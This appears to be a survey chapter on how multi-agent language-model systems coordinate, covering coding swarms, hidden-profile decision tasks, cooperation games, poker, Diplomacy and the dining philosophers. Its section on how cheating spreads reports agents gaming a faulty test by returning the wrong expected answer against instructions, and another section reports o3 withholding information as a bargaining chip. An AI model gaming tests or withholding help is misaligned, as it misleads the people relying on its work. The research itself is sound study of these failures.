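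Taking turns worked almost as well as giving one agent all the work, because the second agent could read what the first had written. But taking turns would be far too slow for hundreds of agents. Agents also sometimes overwrote their predecessor's work, in 30% of handovers when they could see the history of edits and 15% when they couldn't. Agents that saw the history often judged the earlier change to be a failed attempt at their own request and replaced it, while the others tended to treat it as an ordinary part of the program and build on it.

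When Mediratta and colleagues gave each agent the other's request word for word and told the two to solve both together, success rose to 56% and 83%. Agents that had to rely on messages evidently failed to pass on much of the important information. But an agent with both requests can do the whole job itself, so this result doesn't show that the two learned to cooperate.

### Cursor's swarm, from a browser to SQLite

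Cursor, a company that makes coding software, has tried to solve these problems for swarms of hundreds of agents. Earlier in 2026, its swarm built a web browser from scratch, which worked as a demonstration but was far from finished software. The company then redesigned the swarm and asked it to write SQLite, a widely used database program, in the programming language Rust. Lin describes this project in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*.

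The swarm has two main roles. Planners split a goal into parts, split those again where necessary, and hand out the pieces. Each worker writes the code for one piece. The two roles never overlap, so neither kind of agent fills its context window with details of the other's work. Reviewers check the work, and in the new design a neutral agent settles merge conflicts.

Most of the redesign dealt with particular ways in which agents had got in each other's way.

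| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Two planners design the same component separately | Planners make the design decisions themselves and must ensure that no two parts of the plan decide the same question |
| Planners keep reversing each other's changes | Agents record decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision carries a reference that the compiler checks |
| At a conflict, workers overwrite the other change or abandon their own | A neutral agent merges the two |
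| Popular files grow huge and attract constant conflicts | Workers flag the file, the system blocks new changes to it, and another agent splits it up |
| Workers avoid changing core code even when they should | A worker may make a small change outside its own piece if it leaves a comment that explains why |

Cursor also wrote its own version-control system, because Git's file locking suits one developer but slows down hundreds of agents. Reviewers now see different material, so they are less likely to miss the same mistakes. One might read a worker's full record, and another only the finished code. The agents also keep a short guide, which the harness inserts into every new agent's prompt.

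For SQLite, the swarm had the 835-page manual but no source code, tests or internet access. Lin ran the old and new designs with the same models and time limit, and scored them on a test suite of millions of database queries that the swarm hadn't been told about. After four hours, the new design passed between 73% and 85% of the suite, depending on the models, and the old one between 11% and 77%. Every version of the new swarm later reached 100%.

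The difference was greatest with Cursor's own model, Grok 4.5. The old swarm made 68,000 commits (saved sets of changes) in two hours and had more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Cursor paused it. One file accounted for 7,771 of them. The new swarm made roughly 1,000 commits in the same time and had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. If it kept up that pace, it still had up to one conflict for every two commits, so much of the improvement came from making far fewer commits. The new swarm's programs were also shorter. With Claude Fable 5 as planner, both designs eventually passed the whole suite, but the old one's program had 64,305 lines of code and the new one's had 9,908.

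Because the models stayed the same, these results are good evidence that organisation affects how well a swarm works. They don't show that a swarm beats a single agent, because Lin only informally graded the work that Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 did alone. The models may also have seen SQLite's public source code during training, which would make this job easier than writing a new program of the same size.

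A better model may not work well in a swarm of agents. Cursor wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol, but the agents fell into runaway loops that no other model had produced, apparently because the model took emphatic wording in the instructions too literally. Cursor went back to the older GPT-5.5.

Most of the work didn't need a top model. A swarm with GPT-5.5 in every role cost $10,565, while one with Opus 4.8 as planner and the cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker cost $1,339 and produced work of similar quality. In the web research tests by Kim and colleagues, by contrast, strong helpers mattered slightly more than a strong lead. A likely reason is that a detailed plan can specify most of what a coder must do, but not what a researcher will find in the sources.

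### Ten to eighty agents build a game

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment with much less organisation. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for web browsers. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and all of them shared a forum and a codebase. Some swarms were just told to form teams, while others got a list of teams to form or a chief executive that handed out assignments. These differences had little effect.

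Anthropic measured coordination in two ways. An agent that wants to add its changes to the main version opens a pull request, and the merge rate is the share of these requests that the swarm had merged by the end. Code sharing measures how much of an agent's work is in files that others also wrote. It is the average proportion of each file that other agents wrote, with more weight given to files where the agent wrote more itself.

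Suppose an agent wrote 900 of the 1,000 lines in one file and 100 of the 1,000 in another. Others wrote 10% of the first file and 90% of the second, so the agent's score is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90%, or 18%. An agent that never shares a file scores zero.

| Models | Merge rate | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Low, and much lower in larger swarms | Agents worked on the same files |
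| Claude Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | High | Very low |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | High | Relatively high |

With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they merged few of them. The agents often made conflicting changes, which they then abandoned. Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same moment gave their line of work the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

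Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by keeping to their own files. When only one agent edits each file, Git has no conflicting changes to reconcile, so nearly everything merges. A high merge rate can therefore mean that the agents hardly worked together. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, both shared files and merged most of its work. It belongs to a cheaper line of models than Opus and Mythos, so this skill did not simply rise with general ability. The experiment can't show whether Sonnet 5's result was due to its training or something else.

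But more sharing isn't always better. Human programmers also divide a project so that people rarely need to edit the same file, and Cursor's redesign aimed for that. Neither measure shows whether the parts fit together. None of the swarms made a good game. All the games ran too fast for human players and had confusing interfaces.

### Who checks the whole program

When each agent looks after its own part of a program, a fault in the finished program may be no agent's responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied this with a manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The manager split a job into eight parts and handed them out, and the coders couldn't message each other.

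One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment costs $4,000 and sending a patient home costs $500, so the budget allows treatment for only 14 patients in 100. But 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so no program could meet both goals. The researchers measured how many cases each program caught and used a single agent's choice as the standard.

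Teams gave up far more safety than single agents did, at least with the stronger models. A team of Mythos Preview agents caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than one agent, and teams of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 caught about 35 points fewer. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1, the gap was 5 points or less. In a second job, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the gap for the other models was 12 to 17 points. Greater ability didn't reliably make teams safer or less safe.

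Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Another model read the records of each run and noted whether any agent had tested the whole program on real data, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than a single agent, even though each team had nine agents. A coder that noticed a problem might decide it was outside its assignment.

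Across all the models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than a team. The difference shrank to 4 points after the researchers controlled for testing, noticing and fixing problems. This statistical association doesn't prove that missing checks caused the gap. The same factors accounted for much less of the gap for the news recommender.

Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help, and neither did sending all concerns to the manager or having agents review each other's parts. Naming one coder as safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any file, worked better. It raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. A safety document that the manager wrote before dividing the work alone raised it by 15 points. The document didn't make agents test more, so it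 probably led them to make more cautious choices within their own parts. Combining the safety lead and the document raised the share by 32 points, and was the only remedy that worked consistently across models on the sepsis task.

These scores measure priorities more than competence, because a program could catch every case by treating everyone and ignoring the budget. But the finding about responsibility is consistent with the MAST list, in which approving incorrect work was among the more common failures.

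### Conditions for accepting a piece of work

In *AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026), the harness gives every piece of work one agent responsible for doing it, a supervisor to review it, a description of the expected result and conditions for accepting it. The harness doesn't let an agent start a piece of work until supervisors have accepted all the results it depends on. An agent whose code expects a dictionary would have to wait until a supervisor had confirmed that the other agent's function returns one.

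Li and colleagues tested this on LongCLI-Bench, which consists of 20 long programming jobs. A job counts as done only if the new features work and nothing that worked before has broken. Compared with a single agent on the same model, the system raised the success rate by 10 percentage points for MiniMax-M3, 12.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 15 for GPT-5.6-Luna. Each job was attempted twice, so those gains are four, five and six extra successes out of 40 attempts. All three models improved in both rounds of attempts, so luck is a less likely explanation.

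The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered, and tested each version on 117 problems from Plancraft, the Minecraft crafting test.

| Arrangement, all with GPT-5.6-Luna | Success |
|---|---|
| One agent | 61% |
| Full system | 74% |
| Without written conditions for accepting work | 70% |
| Without review by a supervisor | 62% |
| Several agents that never communicate | 70% |
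| Lead agent with three helpers | 49% |

Nearly all of the gain disappeared without review. Review had barely helped Srinivasan and colleagues' teams, but those teams had to choose which of two goals to sacrifice, whereas a reviewer in Plancraft can compare a result with a definite target.

Agents that never communicated came within 4 points of the full AutoSwarm system, a difference of five problems in a single run. Kim and colleagues had found that non-communicating agents did much worse than one agent on the same test, but they only combined the agents' outputs, while Li and colleagues let the agents act in one shared environment. Much of AutoSwarm's 14-point gain over a single agent could therefore come from using several agents, whether or not anyone assigns them responsibilities.

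## Agents that each hold part of the information

The pairs of programmers failed partly because neither agent had seen the other's request. Groups that don't share code can have the same problem. Their members have to combine what each knows, and may also have to notice that one of them is wrong.

### A hidden-profile example

Psychologists study this situation with hidden profiles, which are group decisions like the one that Anthropic used, where the shared facts point to the wrong option. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the method in 1985. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, adapted it for AI agents in a benchmark called HiddenBench. In one of its tasks, four agents choose where to evacuate people. All four know the following:

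- West City is across a bridge, and its hotels have supplies ready.
- East Town is through a tunnel and offers shelter and volunteers.
- North Hill has a school with little privacy. A mudslide blocks the walking trails to it, but there is also a driveway.

Each agent also has one fact of its own.

| Agent | Private fact |
|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the level of the bridge |
| 2 | A dam upstream will release water in a minute |
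| 3 | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel |
| 4 | A massive fire is blocking the supply truck |

North Hill is the right answer, because the first two private facts together mean the bridge will flood and the last two mean the tunnel is blocked. On the shared facts alone, it looks like the worst choice. None of the private facts settles much by itself, so an agent may not realise its own fact matters. Voting without discussion doesn't help. It can cancel out random mistakes, but here the shared facts lead all four agents to the same mistake.

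People find these tasks hard too. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) describes two biases behind the failures. Groups mention shared facts more often than private ones, and members tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. On three hidden-profile tasks, Li and colleagues found that about 13% of people chose correctly before discussion and 39% after it, compared with 60% of people who had all the facts from the start. The figures for GPT-4.1 were 1%, 23% and 73%.

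### Groups compared with one informed agent

Anthropic tested groups of four agents on hidden profiles, in which each agent holds only part of the information needed for a decision. The agents discussed two options in a decision about hiring, investment or buying property, and then voted. Over 400 episodes for each model, groups running Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups running other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the decisions themselves were easy.

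If four agents voted by tossing coins, at least three of them would pick the right option 31% of the time (5 times out of 16), so groups running the other models did about as well as chance, or worse.

HiddenBench shows a similar gap across 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. Groups averaged 30.1%, while single agents given all the facts averaged 80.7%. The best groups, which ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67%, but the same model alone reached 98%. Versions of GPT-5 did little better in groups than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

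Anthropic found that group performance rose with a model's intelligence, but Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy alone reliably predicted how well its groups performed. Anthropic compared models from one company, and the big improvement came from a single model. Differences in training could easily hide a similar trend among models from different companies.

### Getting private facts into the discussion

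To find out where groups go wrong, Li and colleagues changed the discussion in several ways and tested each version on 18 tasks.

| Kind of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4% | 17% |
| An extra agent summarises what the others have said | 24% | 71% |
| A short procedure for exchanging facts | 80% | 73% |
| Each agent's first message contains all its facts | 93% | 98% |

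The last row shows that the agents can combine the facts once they see them. What they fail to do is bring them up.

The short procedure doesn't tell agents that their information differs. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts, and votes. The procedure raised GPT-4.1's score close to the 85% that Mythos 5 reached without such help, though the two models were tested on different tasks. The gains may be unusually large, because Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 17% on this sample, compared with 55% on the full benchmark.

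Instructions helped less than the procedure did. On three tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything raised their accuracy from 23% to 47%. Telling one agent in four to disagree with the rest raised it to 49%, but the same change lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 89% to 31%. Longer discussions didn't reliably help, since GPT-4.1 scored 23% with 15 rounds and 13% with 20.

### When a correct minority can win

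A group can fail even after one of its members has worked out the answer. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple model of this. An agent that disagrees with the majority hides its dissent and states the majority's answer with probability c. If it does, it also adopts that answer as its own with probability a. When agents voice their dissent, others reconsider, and γ is the net rate at which this turns wrong answers into right ones.

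Suppose that nearly everyone starts out wrong. In each round, the number of agents with the right answer is multiplied by

Λ = 1 − c × a + (1 − c) × γ.

The term c × a is the loss from agents that give in to the majority, and (1 − c) × γ is the gain from agents that speak up. The correct minority grows if Λ is above 1, which happens when c is below γ/(γ + a). With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, that threshold is about 55%. The minority then grows by 16% per round if agents withhold dissent 40% of the time, but shrinks by 17% per round if they withhold it 70% of the time.

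The researchers tested nine language models on hidden-profile tasks. They also asked each agent for a private answer, telling it that no one would see the reply. As the formula predicts, the further a group's rate of withholding rose above the critical value, the less the group gained from discussion. When the researchers made agents always state the majority's answer, the gain nearly disappeared. Making them always state their own answer helped only one of four models, GPT-4o-mini, because the other three already gave the same answers in public and in private.

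Reasoning models withheld disagreement less often but adopted the majority's answer more readily. They also tended to share only the evidence that supported their own answer. The same model gained more from discussion with reasoning switched off, so a feature that helps a model working alone can make it work less well in a group.

### Why one level of trust can't fix both failures

An agent that never gives in to the majority has the opposite problem when the lone dissenter is lying. Anthropic tested whether a listener notices an unreliable source. The listener makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, but can't see the conditions itself. Four scripted scouts send it partly overlapping reports, and one scout lies at a fixed rate. The listener gets no warning, but the lies eventually contradict the honest scouts' reports.

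Newer models came closer to the best possible decisions. As the unreliable scout lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy on route decisions stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%.

In both tests, an agent can face three sources that favour one option and a single source that favours the other. In the hidden profile, the single source has the decisive fact. In the scout test, it is lying. Suppose an agent follows a lone source with probability t, whatever the circumstances. It will be right in a share t of the hidden-profile cases and 1 − t of the lying cases. If the two are equally common, its overall accuracy is

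½ × t + ½ × (1 − t) = 50%,

whatever the value of t. Making the agent more trusting fixes one failure and worsens the other by the same amount.

To do better, the agent has to tell the two cases apart. One clue is whether other sources have observed the same thing. A false report about a road contradicts other scouts' reports on that road, whereas the news about the dam contradicts only the other agents' conclusion, not their facts. Another clue is how often the source has been right before. Anthropic points out that human institutions make such distinctions, for example when courts discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness.

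*Right Answers, Wrong States* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents on healthcare and disaster-response decisions in which each agent had part of the evidence and one agent's evidence was misleading. On average across seven models and three sets of tasks, teams gave the right answer 64.7% of the time but identified the misleading source only 14.3% of the time. Larger models often gave better answers without improving as much at identifying the source.

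Teams could believe the false evidence and still answer correctly, because many questions didn't depend on it. The false evidence then stayed in the team's shared record. When the researchers used such records to write broader treatment plans, 43% were inconsistent with plans based on accurate records. A team's score on one question can therefore overstate how well the team has separated true information from false.

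### Helping others at no cost

Agents sometimes withhold information that another agent asks for. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, designed a game in which agents lose nothing by helping each other. Ten agents, all running the same model, start with different pieces of information out of a total of 100. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. A public directory shows who holds what. Agents can send unlimited messages and keep a copy of everything they send. They are told to maximise the group's total revenue, but sending a piece doesn't increase the sender's own revenue.

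The best strategy is to ask for every missing piece, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A task then takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each should complete about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A program that followed this strategy completed 204.

A low score could mean that agents won't help or that they can't play the game properly. To separate the two, the researchers automated one side of the communication at a time. In one version, the harness sent all the requests, so the agents mainly had to answer them. In the other, the harness answered every request, so the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks. The researchers also tried adding the best strategy to the instructions and paying the sender a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece. The table shows the tasks completed as a share of the program's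 204.

| Model | Original game | Automatic requests | Automatic answers | Strategy in instructions | Bonus for sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 81% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 69% | 62% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 63% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% | 82% | 67% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 77% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% | 37% | 33% |
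| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 31% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 10% | 7% |

OpenAI's o3 is the clearest case of unwillingness to share information. It played almost perfectly when the harness answered requests on its behalf, but otherwise scored below the weaker o3-mini. About 39% of its private reasoning notes contained language about withholding or bargaining, including a plan to use one piece as "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote such notes. The small bonus nearly tripled o3's score, although it may have worked partly by reminding o3 that sending information was useful. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, answered requests well but was poor at asking for what it needed.

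The method doesn't separate the two causes perfectly. Unwillingness alone can't explain why o3-mini fell from 50% to 17% when the harness took over the requests, because its agents could already refuse to help in the original game. They also submitted only 61% of the tasks for which they had all the pieces, down from 95%, and almost none of their notes mentioned withholding. The large number of automatic requests may have distracted them.

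Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between these scores and the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a popular measure of general ability (r = 0.16). But with only eight models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. o3 cooperated less than the less able o3-mini, but the study is too small to show that ability generally makes no difference.

### Exchanging facts and combining them

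The agents in HiddenBench could easily combine facts once they had shared them. Other tasks are difficult even when agents communicate freely. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided data among 2 to 100 agents and told them what to compute. Its 1,620 experiments covered every combination of 30 tasks, six group sizes, three ways of communicating and three open models.

The tasks have three levels of difficulty. In the simplest, one agent can collect a result from everyone, for example to find the largest number. In the middle level, agents mostly need information from their neighbours, as in calculating a running total. In the hardest, any agent may need data from any other, as in sorting a list. Every agent has to submit the complete answer.

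The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 36.9%. The next table shows results for GPT-OSS-120B. The first figure in each pair is for one agent with all the data, and the second is for the team. The amount of data grows with team size, so the single agent's task gets harder too.

| Team size | Simplest tasks | Middle level | Hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% / 82% | 90% / 62% | 80% / 41% |
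| 10 | 77% / 51% | 73% / 22% | 60% / 9% |
| 50 | 33% / 18% | 30% / 6% | 27% / 0% |

The agents usually chose a sensible way to communicate. When they had to find the largest number, they sent their results to one agent, and when they had to sort a list, nearly every agent messaged all the others. But they often failed to turn those messages into a correct answer.

A simple calculation shows why combining information can be so much harder than exchanging it. Suppose 100 agents each send one number to a collector, which handles each number correctly 99% of the time and otherwise leaves it out. If the task is to find the largest number, the collector is right 99% of the time, because it only needs to include that one number. If the task is to add up all the numbers, the collector must include every number, and the chance of that is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

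Liu and colleagues classified about 300 runs. In 112, agents submitted an answer too early, including one agent that had contacted only 28 of 100 agents. In 90, agents ended up with different answers, and in 86 an agent had all the data but miscalculated. Some runs had more than one problem. The researchers attribute the failures to a gap between communication and reasoning, but the most common failure was to stop collecting information too soon. They did not test closed frontier models, so newer agents may do better.

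### The Flag Game

Adding agents gives a group more evidence, but some of that evidence can support a wrong answer. Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) studied this in *Flag Game* by hiding the flag of one of 28 possible countries and showing each agent only one sixteenth of it. In the main version, the agents talk in pairs, with one naming a country and giving a reason while the other listens.

Groups running GPT-4o became more accurate as they grew to 16 agents and less accurate beyond that. The table shows how the runs ended. It gives ranges because the figures depend on how large a majority counts as agreement. The remaining runs ended with no clear pattern.

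| Agents | Agreed on the right country | Agreed on a wrong country | Split between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
| 64 | 37–42% | 0–5% | 34–55% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–59% |

Suppose the flag is Yemen's, which has red, white and black stripes. An agent that sees black can rule out Austria, whose flag is red and white, but an agent that sees only red and white may be sure the answer is Austria. If 30% of pieces convince an agent of the right answer and 15% convince it of the wrong one, a group of four has a 24% chance (0.7^4) of containing no agent that is sure of the right answer. Such a group may agree on a wrong country by chance. In a group of 16, that 24% falls to 0.3%, but there is a 93% chance that at least one agent is sure of the wrong answer. Larger groups nearly always contain agents convinced of each answer, and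 these agents keep persuading the undecided ones.

This explains the shift from wrong agreement to splits, which is large and clear in the data. Pavlova and Tanaka acknowledge that it doesn't by itself explain why accuracy peaks. Their fuller model produces a peak at 32 agents when they account for how misleading the pieces were in each run. The peak is less certain than the shift because, with about 40 runs per group size, the drop in correct agreement between 16 and 128 agents is only five or six runs.

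The best level of trust again depended on the situation. When every agent could see all the others' current answers, telling agents to rely more on those answers raised accuracy from 54% to 81%. When agents talked in pairs, moderate trust worked best, because an agent that trusted too readily could pick up its partner's mistake.

### How cheating spreads

Agents also copy behaviour from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy particular tests. An agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code that failed or reporting the problem, or cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

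Most of the 17 experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. 7% of its agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read their teammates' code, which the harness marked as accepted if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The record could have this effect by suggesting that cheating was allowed or by showing how to do it. Vaid found evidence for both. Agents cheated 44% of the time after merely reading that passing code counts as accepted, compared with 6% when they hadn't read this. Among agents working alone, the number that cheated rose from 4 to 12 out of 60 when they saw a successful cheat with no author or label.

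Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped agents from cheating. When a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% of agents still cheated, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the rejected cheats still cheated. Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better if they came before acceptance. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat wasn't marked as accepted in the record, and 82% did if it was.

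Models differed greatly in how often they copied a teammate's cheating. Seeing a single accepted cheat raised the share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated from 9% to 86%. GPT-5.6-Terra agents cheated 17% of the time without seeing one and 58% of the time after seeing one. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Agents in a group therefore don't inevitably copy a teammate's cheating, though the experiments can't show which part of a model's training prevents it.

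Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Part of that difference may arise because some problems are easier to cheat on, so the experiments that changed only the record are better evidence of copying.

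The habit of cheating could carry over to a new problem. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again later in the same conversation, even though the new problem's record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

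## Agents that compete or have opposed goals

Planning is harder when agents' goals conflict, because an agent's best action depends on what its opponent will do, and the opponent is trying to predict the agent's actions too. A correct Blocksworld plan, by contrast, works whatever anyone else does.

Suppose someone playing rock-paper-scissors chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who notices can play paper every time, winning 50% of rounds and losing 25%. But always playing paper is predictable too, and the first player can switch to scissors. The only strategy that nobody can exploit is to choose at random, with equal chances for all three. When both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy while the other keeps theirs the same. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.

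In rock-paper-scissors, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so the players have nothing to agree on. In most conflicts at work, both sides can gain from an agreement. For example, two agents that need the same computer both do better if they take turns than if they keep interrupting each other. A model can therefore be good at winning without being good at reaching agreement, or the reverse.

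### Poker against a near-perfect opponent

Poker mainly tests skill at winning. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tested each model over 5,000 hands of two-player Texas hold'em against a program that approximates a Nash equilibrium and plays better than any human. It measured results in big blinds per 100 hands, where a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Strong professionals typically win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands against their usual opponents.

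After an adjustment for luck, GPT-4 lost 136 big blinds per 100 hands of poker, about twice as much as a player who folds every hand. GPT-5.3, released less than three years later, lost 16. Newer models are clearly better, but every model still lost.

Some of the losses came from misreading cards. GPT-5.3 was wrong about its own cards in roughly 2% of hands, usually about whether they were of the same suit. It was also predictable: in one common situation, it re-raised only with its very best cards, so an observant opponent would know when to fold. The program doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it couldn't exploit such habits. The models might lose more to a program that does adapt.

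Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, argue that models have learned more about poker than they apply. In their system, conventional software reads the cards and the betting, looks up advice that expert players wrote for that situation, and narrows the choice to a few reasonable actions. The model then picks one. Against the same opposing program, the system cut GPT-5.5's losses from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands and Claude Opus 4.6's from 20.4 to 8.0. But the advice includes tables of how often to play each starting hand, so some of the improvement probably comes from knowledge that the models lacked.

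### Rankings that change with the game

A model that beats its rivals at one game may lose to them at another. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, had leading models from early 2026 play each other at chess and poker, with 40 chess games and 20,000 poker hands per pair. In poker, the models saw the full history of up to 100 hands, including their opponent's hidden cards after each hand, so they had a chance to adapt. In the table, chess results are Elo-style ratings, where a 400-point lead usually means winning about 91% of the points. Poker results are again in big blinds per 100 hands.

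| Model | Chess rating | Poker result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 |
| o3 | 1009 | +29.7 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +12.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | +5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | −15.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | −19.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 |

The two rankings correlate only weakly (about 0.12). Gemini 3 Pro was the best chess player but lost money at poker, where it played very cautiously. It folded 44% of the time when an opponent raised before the shared cards appeared, compared with 8% for GPT-5.2.

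Which model plays poker best also depends on the opponent. GPT-5 mini came last overall by a wide margin but won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4 did far better than Gemini 3 Pro against other models. Against Provost and colleagues' program, however, Grok 4 lost about 60 big blinds per 100 hands, while Gemini 3 Pro lost about 30. The two tests used different settings, which may explain part of this reversal. The winner can also depend on how researchers score the same games. In *Poker Arena* (2026), which tested seven models over 1,000 hands, Claude won the most chips but came fifth on an average of nine skill scores.

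Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also ran about 31,500 games of Werewolf. Two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, and the others try to identify them through discussion and vote them out. The two Gemini models did best as both werewolves and villagers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hurt its team when it played the Seer, a villager with private information about who the werewolves are. The researchers suggest that it had trouble sharing what it knew without attracting suspicion.

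### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven European powers fight over territory. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) explains that players need coalitions even though the game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains, the others lose. Two players can gain together at a third's expense. Players negotiate first and then submit their moves at the same time, and their promises are not binding.

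Meta's Cicero reached human-level play in the game Diplomacy in 2022. It combined a language model with a separate planning algorithm and learned from records of human games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites a later analysis that attributed Cicero's success mainly to better strategy rather than better communication.

Duffy and colleagues tested general models with no special training. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. Larger models tended to score higher, and scores correlated with ratings on Chatbot Arena (r = 0.65). With only 13 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.9. Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation with the same ratings in their game, where players could help others without losing anything themselves. The difference fits the idea that general ability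 helps more with winning than with cooperation, but both studies are too small to establish it.

Good relationships may make it harder to win. OpenAI's o3 stayed on friendly terms with other players while it built a large army, yet it scored about the same as Kimi-K2, which other players liked less. When the researchers removed negotiation, o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi-K2. Each point is worth one captured supply centre, a territory that supports an army or fleet. The researchers suspect that o3's good relationships had made it reluctant to attack.

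Instructions also had a large effect on how well models played Diplomacy. Models often ordered their armies to stay where they were, which wastes a turn. Devstral-Small won nine games out of ten with strongly worded instructions to attack, compared with three under the ordinary instructions. A low score can therefore reflect a cautious style that a few sentences of instruction would change.

### The dining philosophers

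Agents can fail to coordinate even when none of them wants to beat the others. Computer scientists have studied this since the 1960s through the dining philosophers problem. Several philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their right, each holds one fork and waits for a neighbour to put down the other. Nobody can eat, a situation called deadlock.

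*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) assigned an agent to each seat in the dining philosophers problem. At each step, an agent could pick up the left fork, pick up the right fork, release its forks or wait. It could see only its own forks. In some runs all agents chose at the same time, and in others they took turns. The table shows how often runs with GPT-5.2 ended in deadlock, with 20 runs of each kind.

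| Arrangement | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| All choose at once | 95% | 25% |
| All choose at once, with messages | 100% | 65% |
| Take turns | 0% | 0% |
| Take turns, with messages | 10% | 0% |

In one run, all three agents reasoned that a consistent order would prevent trouble, so each picked up its right fork. The idea was sensible, but a consistent order works only if neighbours follow different instructions.

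The arithmetic shows why similar agents are at such a disadvantage. Suppose that all the forks are free and each of N agents picks up its right fork with probability p and its left fork otherwise. The chance of immediate deadlock is

p^N + (1 − p)^N.

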